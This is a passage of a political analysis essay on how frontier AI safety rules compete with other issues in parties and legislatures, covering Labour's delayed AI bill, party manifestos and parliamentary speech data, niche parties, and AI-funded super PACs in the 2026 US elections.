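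The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as support for a general rule of doubting claims about distraction. The experiments do make the critics' version of the claim look weak, at least for people who have just read a few headlines. They are less informative about Leicht's version, because Hoes and Gilardi mainly asked how extinction stories affect concern about present harms, and Leicht is worried about the reverse.

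Participants can also rate every risk a ten, but Senate floor time is limited, and Thune couldn't give every bill a week of it. Two worries can therefore reinforce each other among voters while the bills that address them compete for floor time. The House's electricity bill did not make anyone less afraid of rogue AI agents, but it was on the Senate schedule and the FRONTIER Act wasn't.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that extinction is a useful message for campaigners. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives, whereas concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. But in September, warnings of extinction from people inside the laboratories got senators to write letters within days, which suggests that politicians may respond differently from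 the public.

### Bundling, and the lesson from climate policy

If voters care more about prices and jobs than about model testing, a party could address all three in one package. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes tested this idea for climate policy in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (2020). They asked Americans which they preferred among imaginary climate packages whose contents varied at random. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee raised support.

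The result probably applies to AI, in that adding popular measures to a package makes it more popular. But it shows support for the whole package, not for each part. Suppose a bill on model testing gets 55 per cent support alone, a cap on electricity prices gets 64 per cent alone, and the two together get 65 per cent. The cap adds ten points to the package and testing adds only one, so a negotiator who had to drop one of them would probably drop testing.

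Climate policy also imposes costs on voters that testing rules mostly don't. A carbon tax makes petrol more expensive, so it helps to give voters something in return. A testing rule costs the average household almost nothing, and most people already say they favour such rules. Its sponsors need more floor time, more Republican votes in the Senate and a president's signature. A more popular package would help them get these only if it made politicians afraid to withhold them.

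Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022 without a single Republican vote, in a package with health care and tax measures. They had the support of a Democratic president, who had asked for the bill, and they used the budget process, which avoids the filibuster but is open only to provisions that mainly change spending or revenue. A duty to let verifiers inspect a company's models would probably not qualify.

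## Party reputations and election promises on AI

Political scientists use the term issue ownership for a party's reputation among voters as the one that cares about an issue or handles it best. Democrats gained this reputation on the environment in the decades after 1970, when the US Senate passed the Clean Air Act unanimously. When Democrats passed their climate law in 2022, no Republican in Congress voted for it. No party clearly owns AI safety yet, and supporters of AI safety may not want one to.

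### How a party comes to own an issue

John Petrocik argued in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996) that voters trust each party with certain problems because of the groups that support it and what it has done in office. Americans have tended to trust Democrats with pensions and health care, and Republicans with taxes and defence. A candidate can't change these reputations in one campaign, so it makes more sense to get voters thinking about the issues on which they already trust the candidate's party. Trust on some other issues shifts more easily. For example, a recession under one party's president can lead voters to trust the other party more with the economy for an election or two.

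Later researchers separated the two halves of the definition, caring about an issue and handling it well. Voters may think that a green party cares most about the environment and still trust a larger party to run environmental policy. For a narrow technical goal, caring probably matters more, because a bill that few voters follow needs someone willing to spend time on it. Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) found that American parties in power give the issues they own more money and legislation. It didn't find that they get better results on those issues, and it found that they respond less to public opinion on them than on other issues. A party that owns AI as an issue may therefore pass a testing law sooner, but the law won't necessarily be better.

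Parties have good reason to fold a new issue into subjects they already own. A party with union support can talk about AI and layoffs using arguments, experts and allies it has had for decades, but it would have to start almost from nothing on model evaluation. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, cite earlier research on digital policy, including work by König and Wenzelburger, which similarly found that parties often avoid a technology while it is unclear which party owns the issue, then interpret it through their existing ideology once they take it up.

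Ownership also has a drawback, because the other party may turn against a cause that its rival gets credit for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing bill that neither party owns has a 20 per cent chance of a floor vote in the US Senate and, if it gets one, a 50 per cent chance of finding 60 supporters. Its overall chance is 10 per cent. If Democrats make it a signature cause, the chance of a floor vote might rise to 80 per cent while the chance of finding enough Republicans falls to 10 per cent, lowering its overall chance to 8 per cent. In the House of Commons, where a governing party can usually pass a bill alone, the same rise in the chance of a vote would raise the bill's overall chance from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent.

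The environment shows that this disadvantage can be large, though party ownership of the issue only partly explains the partisan divide over it. American parties drifted apart on most subjects in those decades, and climate policy is expensive for states that produce coal and oil.

### AI in party manifestos

Manifestos are a natural place to look for a party that owns AI as an issue, but most parties have said little about AI in them. *AI governance in the spotlight* covers every party's manifesto for the 2023 Dutch election. Most of the parties put little emphasis on AI, and most of their proposals reacted to problems that had already occurred. This is a bad sign for supporters of frontier safety, who want rules against disasters that haven't happened yet.

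In *New Issue, Old Topics?*, Goldmann and Weissenbach (2025) examined manifestos from major parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland for the June 2024 European elections and interviewed members of the European Parliament. Chueri and Törnberg drew on that chapter to predict that left-wing parties would treat AI as a matter of protecting workers, and liberal and conservative parties as a matter of growth. By the time of those elections, national manifestos in Germany were mentioning digital policy more often, but HIIG's *European elections and digital policy* still described the subject as not fully politicised.

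### What 33 parliaments say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg tested their predictions on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026. They mostly used lower-house debates and left out procedural remarks. They searched the speeches using dictionaries of AI terms in many languages and found 19,411 that were possibly relevant. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to classify whether each of these connected AI or automation to work, which left 5,317.

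The model also recorded whether a speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done about it. It was given the text of each speech but not the speaker's party. Its judgements of relevance matched a human coder's on 97.8 per cent of 538 speeches. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement on those was 85.8 per cent.

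AI and work was still a small subject at the end of the period. In early 2026, about 1.7 per cent of speeches were in the broad AI group, and about a third of those concerned work. Speeches on AI and work therefore made up less than 0.6 per cent of all speeches, though that was three times their share in 2023.

Enablement and investment, such as subsidies for firms or new computing infrastructure, made up 55.2 per cent of the proposed responses that speakers mentioned. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, and training 20.6 per cent. Compensation for people who lose out, including unemployment benefits, shorter working hours and a basic income, made up 2.3 per cent. Political scientists had expected much more compensation, based on earlier research on automation.

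| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat, in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulation |
| Greens | More often threat than opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats, radical right | Opportunity, in 80 to 86% of speeches | Enablement |

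The percentages in the table are model estimates and cover only speeches that expressed a clear view. A single speech could count as presenting AI as both a threat and an opportunity. Surprisingly, radical right politicians talked about AI much as the mainstream right did, emphasising competitiveness and the danger of falling behind, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties.

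Party families differed much less in how often they raised AI than in how they described it, and Chueri and Törnberg conclude that no family clearly owns the issue in terms of attention. They found that parties in government talked more about opportunity and enablement, while opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation, even after accounting for party family, country and year. This is a reason to discount what an opposition party promises about regulating AI, though it doesn't show that taking office changes a party's views.

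The study covers AI and work, not frontier safety. It would have left out a speech about testing models for biological weapons risks unless the speech also mentioned jobs. Even the speeches in favour of regulation were seldom about anything similar, and the largest group of them, 36.1 per cent, concerned copyright, creative work and the media. The broad AI group sets a rough ceiling on frontier safety, which can't have taken up much more than 1.7 per cent of debate in early 2026 and probably took up far less. The data end before the warnings of September 2026, so the ceiling may have risen since.

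### Both American parties are divided

In late 2026, Democrats and Republicans in Washington disagreed about AI within their own parties as well as with each other. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over ten years. A few months later, as Chueri and Törnberg note, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop new AI data centres from being built. Other Democrats, such as Zoe Lofgren, were wary of strict rules.

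Republicans were divided in a different way, between Donald Trump, who dismissed the danger, and senators such as John Thune and Josh Hawley, who saw a role for Congress.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Require outside evaluation of leading developers | Lori Trahan, Chris Van Hollen | Jay Obernolte |
| Have government experts test models | Richard Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar | Josh Hawley |
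| Let states keep stricter safety rules | Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer | Celeste Maloy |
| Resist strict frontier rules | Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, on SB 1047 | Donald Trump, Mike Johnson |

Every row has names from both parties, which is unusual for a prominent subject in Congress. Voters struggle to see where a party stands on AI safety when its best-known members contradict one another. This helps a testing bill overcome a filibuster, because a Republican can still vote for it without seeming to join the other side. It also means leaders in either party can let the bill fail without damaging a reputation they care about.

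The parties were far apart on data centres in Newsweek's ratings, which suggests that data centres are closer to becoming one party's issue. That is one more reason to keep a testing bill out of the data centre dispute.

The table can't show how many members hold each position or how strongly they hold it. Trump's position also matters more than those of the other Republicans listed, because a president does more than any senator to define what the party stands for.

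### Labour's promise

Britain is a better test than the United States of whether a broad party will deliver a narrow rule, because a British government with a majority needs no votes from its opponents. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*. This is a good example of a narrow technical goal. Labour then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons and governed alone.

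The promise started to weaken within weeks. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws for the coming session, said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. But The Independent noted that it didn't announce the AI bill that earlier reports had predicted. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted 40 legislative initiatives in the speech and called the omission unexpected. Neither the speech nor the official briefing notes indicated what the rules would contain, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

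There was talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024, but it never appeared. The Computer Weekly opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* complained about 20 months after the first speech that there had been no bill or consultation.

In June 2025, the Guardian gave two reasons for the delay. Labour had planned a short bill that would make companies hand over their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. Ministers first put it off to align with the Trump administration, because they worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They then decided on a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright, which had set musicians, writers and film-makers against the technology industry. The testing requirement, which affected only a handful of companies, now had to wait for the government to settle the much larger dispute over copyright.

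The comprehensive bill didn't arrive either. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills but, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, no plans for further regulation of AI. It included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* said the government was now spreading digital policy across many bills.

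By July, Labour had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. He abolished the technology department, which led to questions in the House of Lords about funding and strategy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). But he also gave the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet, so the reorganisation may have raised AI's standing while disrupting the officials who worked on it.

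### The reasons for not legislating

Ministers gave new reasons for not introducing a bill in autumn 2026, after the warnings from AI researchers had reached Britain too. At Labour's party conference, Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

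John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime. And a rule about training in Britain doesn't cover the models most people there use, which companies train in California and sell to British customers.

In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) on 12 October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but added that no country could deal with AI's risks alone. In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he said the government might strengthen its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI cyberattacks and loss of control. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan did not announce a separate AI bill.

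The government tabled a clause for that bill shortly afterwards. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. She says a developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. She objects that Parliament would have very little time to examine the clause.

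If Smith's reading is right, the government was using a bill about something else to seek part of what Labour had promised. But the power depends on who uses a model, so it differs from a duty on everyone who develops a powerful one.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found in November that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Labour members held seven of the committee's eleven seats. The report lists ten gaps, including no legal power to access models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release.

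Burnham accepted much of the substance when senior members of Parliament questioned him on 30 November. The AI Security Institute had just warned him that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He set out four principles: human control, transparency with rapid incident reporting, independent verification of developers' safety work, and AI for good (transcript published by the committee's chair as Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He said even people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed.

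However, he offered these as the start of an international conversation. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, also called on nations to act together. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers wanted agreement there before any dedicated law at home.

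Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further in an interview on 6 December and rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that companies in the United States and China develop most frontier models, so a British law might lead them to keep their newest ones out of Britain. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6.

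### Would a law cost Britain access to models?

The argument about access is a serious one, because British companies need good models to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers will use other models to exploit. Smith cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union.

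These figures give little support to Reynolds's view. Britain had no frontier safety law, so its 7 per cent must have other causes. The EU does have one, along with strict rules on privacy and competition, and if these laws explain the whole difference, they affected about four releases in a hundred. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by leaving it out. One important model could also matter more than several minor ones.

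The content of the law would matter too. The AI Security Institute already tests some models before release by agreement with the companies, and Narayan told Parliament in October that its scientists were evaluating Gemini 4 Argon. A legal duty to continue this cooperation would add little burden for the companies. A power to block a release would burden them more, which makes Reynolds's worry more plausible in that case. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model, or any action when the government and a company disagree about its safety.

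### One sentence with two promises

Labour made its frontier promise in the same manifesto sentence as a promise to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and it has kept the deepfake promise. In his October speech, Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for standing up to "the richest man in the world" to do so. He was also proud of announcing a social media ban for children under 16, which most people would not consider a narrow technical measure.

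The two promises allow a comparison that is unusually close for politics, because the same party made both in the same manifesto and had the same majority to pass them. The government delivered the one that voters understood at once, and it was evidently willing to confront a powerful foreign businessman when the public cared about the result. The comparison isn't perfect, because Parliament can ban an act by individuals in a few lines, while a testing regime needs standards, staff and the companies' cooperation. Still, the outcome fits Leicht's expectation that public concern about AI would lead to laws on other harms rather than on frontier safety.

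Labour's breadth seems to have hurt the frontier rule in at least two ways. First, the rule conflicted with goals that ministers cared about more, since economic growth came first among the five missions in Labour's manifesto and the party also wanted more data centres and a thriving AI industry. Second, Labour decided to combine the rule with copyright. A party devoted entirely to AI safety might also have hesitated, since it too would have had to govern a country that depends on American models. But that dependence was already known in 2024, when Labour made the promise.

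### How often parties keep their promises

Governing parties keep their pledges more often than the British case might suggest. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their pledges at least in part, and those that governed alone had the best record, whether or not they had a legislative majority. Labour had every advantage the study identifies, but it hadn't introduced the bill after more than two years.

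In coalition governments, a party was more likely to keep a pledge if it held the prime minister's post or if one of its partners had made a similar pledge. The second condition suggests that broad alliances can be useful, because when two governing parties have promised the same testing rule, each has a reason to complain if the other neglects it. Labour had no coalition partner that could complain in this way.

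The comparison needs some care because Thomson and colleagues counted pledges of all kinds, many of them easier to carry out than a new regulatory system. Their average is a poor guide to technical pledges that few voters remember, which could well be kept less often. Labour hasn't kept its promise yet, but it still has time because it doesn't have to call an election until 2029. A researcher might eventually mark the promise as partly kept if the cyber bill gives ministers real power over developers.

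The research is more discouraging for American Democrats, because parties outside the executive kept significantly fewer of their pledges than governing parties did, and Democrats will still not hold the presidency in 2027.

British voters who want the frontier AI safety law that Labour promised have few ways to insist on it, because voting against Labour would also mean voting against its policies on hospitals and wages. Ministers can therefore postpone the bill for another session without expecting to lose many seats.

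## Single-issue parties, groups and campaign funds

A British voter who wants Labour's AI law could in principle support a small party devoted only to that issue. Such a party would have no hospital plans to save by giving up model testing, but it would lack a majority and still need larger parties to vote for its text. In the United States, people with strong views on AI rules have mostly set up campaign funds instead of parties. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI funds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

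### Measuring a niche party

*The niche party concept and its measurement* (Meyer and Miller, 2015) defines a niche party as one that "emphasizes policy areas neglected by its competitors". Those areas don't have to be new. The Swedish Christian Democrats started in the 1960s as a protest over religion in schools, one of the oldest issues in European politics.

To measure how niche a party is, Meyer and Miller compare its attention to each policy area with the average attention of its rivals, giving larger rivals more weight:

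nicheness = √[(1/N) Σ (x − X)²]

N is the number of policy areas, x is the party's share of attention to an area, and X is its rivals' average share. The parties below are invented.

| Party and size | Economy | Health | Defence | AI safety | Nicheness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 45% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 11.0 |
| B, 45% | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 10.2 |
| C, 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 46.5 |

If party A then gives AI safety a fifth of its manifesto and cuts everything else in proportion, party C's score falls from 46.5 to about 40.6, even though party C's manifesto hasn't changed.

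To compare parties within one country, Meyer and Miller subtract the rivals' average score from each party's own. With only two parties, each is the same distance from the other, so the subtraction leaves both at zero. Meyer and Miller conclude that the concept is useful only where there are at least three parties, which makes it a poor fit for the US Congress.

In *Towards a renewal of the niche party concept*, Bischof objects that the measure ignores how narrow a party's programme is. A party could score highly by stressing ten neglected subjects, and if model testing were one of them, it would compete with the other nine. He therefore also requires a niche party to limit itself to a few neglected subjects. This condition probably matters more than the score to anyone worried about diluting a narrow goal.

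### Ignore, oppose or absorb

The political scientist Bonnie Meguid argued that whether niche parties in Western Europe grew or faded depended largely on how the big parties responded to them, because big parties can change both how much voters think about an issue and which party voters trust on it.

| Big party's response | Attention to the issue | Party that voters link with it | Small party's vote |
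|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the issue | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Opposes the small party's position | Rises | The small party | Rises |
| Absorbs the position | Rises | Increasingly the big party | Falls |

A big party may choose to oppose a small one, even though this helps the small party, because it can also hurt a big rival. In Meguid's account, the French Socialists attacked the far-right National Front in the 1980s partly because its growth took votes from the mainstream right.

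Being absorbed may be the best of the three outcomes for people who care more about a policy than a party. If a larger party adopted an AI safety party's testing rule and took all its voters, the smaller party's founders could reasonably be pleased. But the rule would then depend on the larger party's schedule and other promises. Labour, for example, adopted a testing rule as policy in 2024 but did not introduce a bill.

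### Whether broadening costs votes

In *Ethno-Regional Parties Cannot Be Everything to Everyone*, Bergman and Efe (2025) tested whether parties that speak for a region or an ethnic group, such as the Scottish National Party, can grow by taking up more issues. They compared changes in each party's specialisation with changes in its vote, using 152 observations of parties from 64 elections in eight countries between 1968 and 2020.

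The result depended on the effective number of parties in parliament, which applies the squared-share formula to parties instead of issues. The table applies the main model's coefficients to a party whose score on the specialisation index rises by 0.1. That is a fairly large increase, since only about 6 per cent of observations were above 0.5.

| Effective number of parties | Predicted change in vote share, in percentage points |
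|---|---|
| 3 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +0.01 |
| 5 | +0.19 |
| 6 | +0.37 |

The benefit of specialising became statistically significant at about 4.75 parties, so a regional party that broadens its programme in a crowded parliament should expect to lose a few votes. Bergman and Efe found no detectable effect where two parties competed for the same regional group, as they did in about a third of cases. They also had no data on individual voters, who may not have noticed the programme changes.

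Other niche parties may have different incentives. Bergman and Efe cite earlier work by Bergman and Flatt, which found that nationalist parties gained votes by broadening their platforms, while green parties risked losing them. The proposed explanation is that voters found nationalists credible on other issues but associated greens only with the environment. A party founded on AI safety would probably face the same risk as the greens, at least at first.

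Staying narrow also helps a party bargain. If it cares little about taxes or farming, it can offer the government its votes on those subjects in return for an AI testing rule. The offer is worth most when the government is a few votes short.

### Two members of the Dutch parliament

The Dutch Party for the Animals shows how far a very small party can get without such leverage. It won two of the 150 seats in the lower house in 2006 and kept both in 2010. Dutch law required slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them but exempted Jewish and Muslim ritual slaughter. Marianne Thieme, the party's leader, introduced a bill to end the exemption.

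The lower house passed the bill in June 2011 by 116 votes to 30. Before the vote, members of other parties had added an exemption for slaughterers who could prove that their methods caused no extra suffering. A year later the Senate rejected the bill by 51 votes to 21, and many of the votes against came from parties that had supported it in the lower house. By then the government had negotiated a weaker agreement with religious groups and slaughterhouses to stun any animal still conscious after 40 seconds.

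Thieme's party never traded the bill away or gave it lower priority. Because of this focus, parliament considered a subject it would probably have ignored otherwise. But other parties decided what the bill said and whether it became law, so the bargaining that might have happened inside a broad party happened between parties instead. The case is also only loosely comparable to AI testing, because a dispute about religious freedom attracts far more attention than a rule on model audits.

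### Parties founded on AI

The best-known parties founded around AI have had aims other than safety. Denmark's Synthetic Party, which took its programme from a chatbot, tried to stand in the 2022 general election but didn't collect enough signatures. Team Mirai, founded by the Japanese engineer Takahiro Anno, won a seat in the upper house in July 2025 on a promise to use technology to improve government. No party founded mainly on AI safety appears to have won a seat in a national parliament, though a tiny one could have run for election without attracting much notice.

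A new party would find the United States especially difficult. In the Netherlands, about 0.7 per cent of the national vote is enough for a seat. If Americans elected the House in the same way, a party with 5 per cent of the vote would have about 22 of the 435 members. But each House district elects one member, and the candidate with the most votes wins, so a party with 5 per cent in every district would win no seats. Voters know this and tend not to vote for parties that are unlikely to win. Many states also require a new party to collect thousands of signatures to appear on the ballot.

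Yet American parties are unusually open to outsiders, because voters choose the candidates in primaries. Turnout in primaries is low, and party labels don't help voters choose between candidates from the same party. An organised group with money can therefore influence who represents a major party, as Bawn and colleagues' theory of parties would predict. Such groups usually spend through a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate its advertising with a candidate.

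A super PAC had promoted a narrow technical goal before. In 2022, Protect Our Future spent $24 million in Democratic primaries with the stated aim of preventing pandemics. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. The candidate it spent the most on, Carrick Flynn, lost in Oregon despite more than $10 million in support. He was a first-time candidate who had worked on AI policy.

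### The two AI networks

Two networks dominated AI campaign spending in 2026. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and advocated light regulation and a single set of national rules. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), it aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, then founded Public First to counter it and support stronger safeguards.

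*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compares both to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that built up a huge reserve to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. The spending figures below run to late October.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, $1 million |
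| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spent in primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
| Spent in the general election | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it went to elections. The donation could still increase campaign spending, because a network that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns.

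### The Bores campaign

Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent more than $8.1 million against him before the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Sataua, or about $13 million based on Sledge's total for the two networks. By either estimate, much more AI money was spent for Bores than against him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

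Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*). The result was not clearly a defeat for AI safety, because Lasher also campaigned on the subject (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Voters who cared about AI safety could therefore choose Lasher for unrelated reasons, much as voters can leave a niche party once a larger one has adopted its issue.

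Leading the Future's main target lost, but the district still nominated someone who promised AI safeguards. Both networks can claim some success, though it's impossible to tell from one crowded race how many votes either of them moved.

### Results in November

Both networks spent far less in the general election. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general election races, and watchdogs told him the funds had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The results below come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the money was spent in the primaries.

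| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a fund that promotes data centres | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
| Florida, 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Moskowitz won |
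| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), from Public First | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Ricketts won |

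Democrats won six of these seven races, so the table mostly shows that 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. Public First lost in Florida and Alabama, where it backed Republicans, and won in Colorado, where it opposed one. A fund that supports both parties will look strong or weak depending on which of its candidates were in the losing party.

### What the advertisements were about

To win a race, a fund has to talk about issues that sway voters, and model testing is seldom one of them. Leading the Future's network attacked Bores over his earlier job at the data company Palantir and Palantir's work for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is one of the network's donors. Public First praised Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee for her work on children's online safety.

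The Alliance for a Better Future, which had begun pressing Washington for AI safeguards in March, bought a pro-AI advertisement in Kansas. According to White, the group used it to warn that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate AI "for their benefit". A viewer could easily have taken the advertisement as an argument against regulation.

A single-issue fund's public message can become nearly as broad as a party's. If a candidate wins on immigration or child safety, voters haven't endorsed an AI testing rule, and they won't notice if the candidate forgets about it. The candidate may still feel some obligation to the donors, which could be useful in committee, but this gives other legislators no reason to think testing wins elections.

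AI money itself also became a campaign issue. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four percentage points.

### Does the money deter legislators?

Funds like Leading the Future hope that legislators will avoid an issue for fear of being the next target. This should work best on issues few voters care about. A legislator who drops an AI testing bill loses almost no votes, so even a small risk of an expensive primary is a reason to drop it.

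The sponsors of a narrow bill are also cheap to threaten. At $8.1 million a race, a $100 million fund can target about twelve people. That is enough to target all six original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, but only a small fraction of the 218 members needed to pass it. Recruiting more sponsors therefore gives each of them some protection, which is one benefit of a broad coalition that doesn't depend on trading votes.

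Little in 2026 suggests that the threat stopped the main sponsors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after Leading the Future had started work, although she weakened the bill first. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, and Illinois legislators approved a law that requires outside evaluation. Leading the Future spent about $259,000 to support Obernolte, whose bill would have limited state rules as the network wanted. The network may have influenced what kind of rule legislators proposed more than whether they proposed one.

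However, sponsors are the least likely to be frightened, and a bill that nobody dares to introduce leaves no record. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan compared campaign money to an iceberg, because a group can gain influence by threatening to fund an opponent without ever spending the money. Low spending could therefore mean that a threat failed or that it worked.

The cryptocurrency industry's experience suggests that such a threat can weaken. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. The industry spent $64 million trying to keep him from returning in 2026, but he won. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. She argues that much of its leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear, and that they now have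 less reason to be afraid.

The same may be true of AI. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

### Does opposing money cancel it?

Public First's founders hoped to make it safer for legislators to support AI rules. If one fund spends $8 million against a bill's sponsor and another spends $8 million supporting the sponsor, the effects might roughly cancel out. Election results so far provide little evidence of whether this works. Bores and Singer both lost despite having more AI money supporting them than opposing them, but Bores faced a strong field and Singer was a Republican in a Democratic year.

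Matching an opponent's money is also expensive. Public First put more than half of its primary spending into the Bores race, so a state legislator considering a similar bill would have to wonder whether any money would be left for the next sponsor. Leading the Future created that worry with only about 30 per cent of its own primary spending.

Even if the two sums cancel out in votes, both draw attention to AI. Bores told The Intercept that all that money had helped make AI a bigger issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He has an obvious reason to think so, but a $40 million primary made his bill better known than most state laws.

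The two networks sometimes backed the same candidate. Leading the Future spent $473,000 and Public First spent $808,000 to support Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican. With support from both, Hern had little reason to tell voters where he stood on testing.
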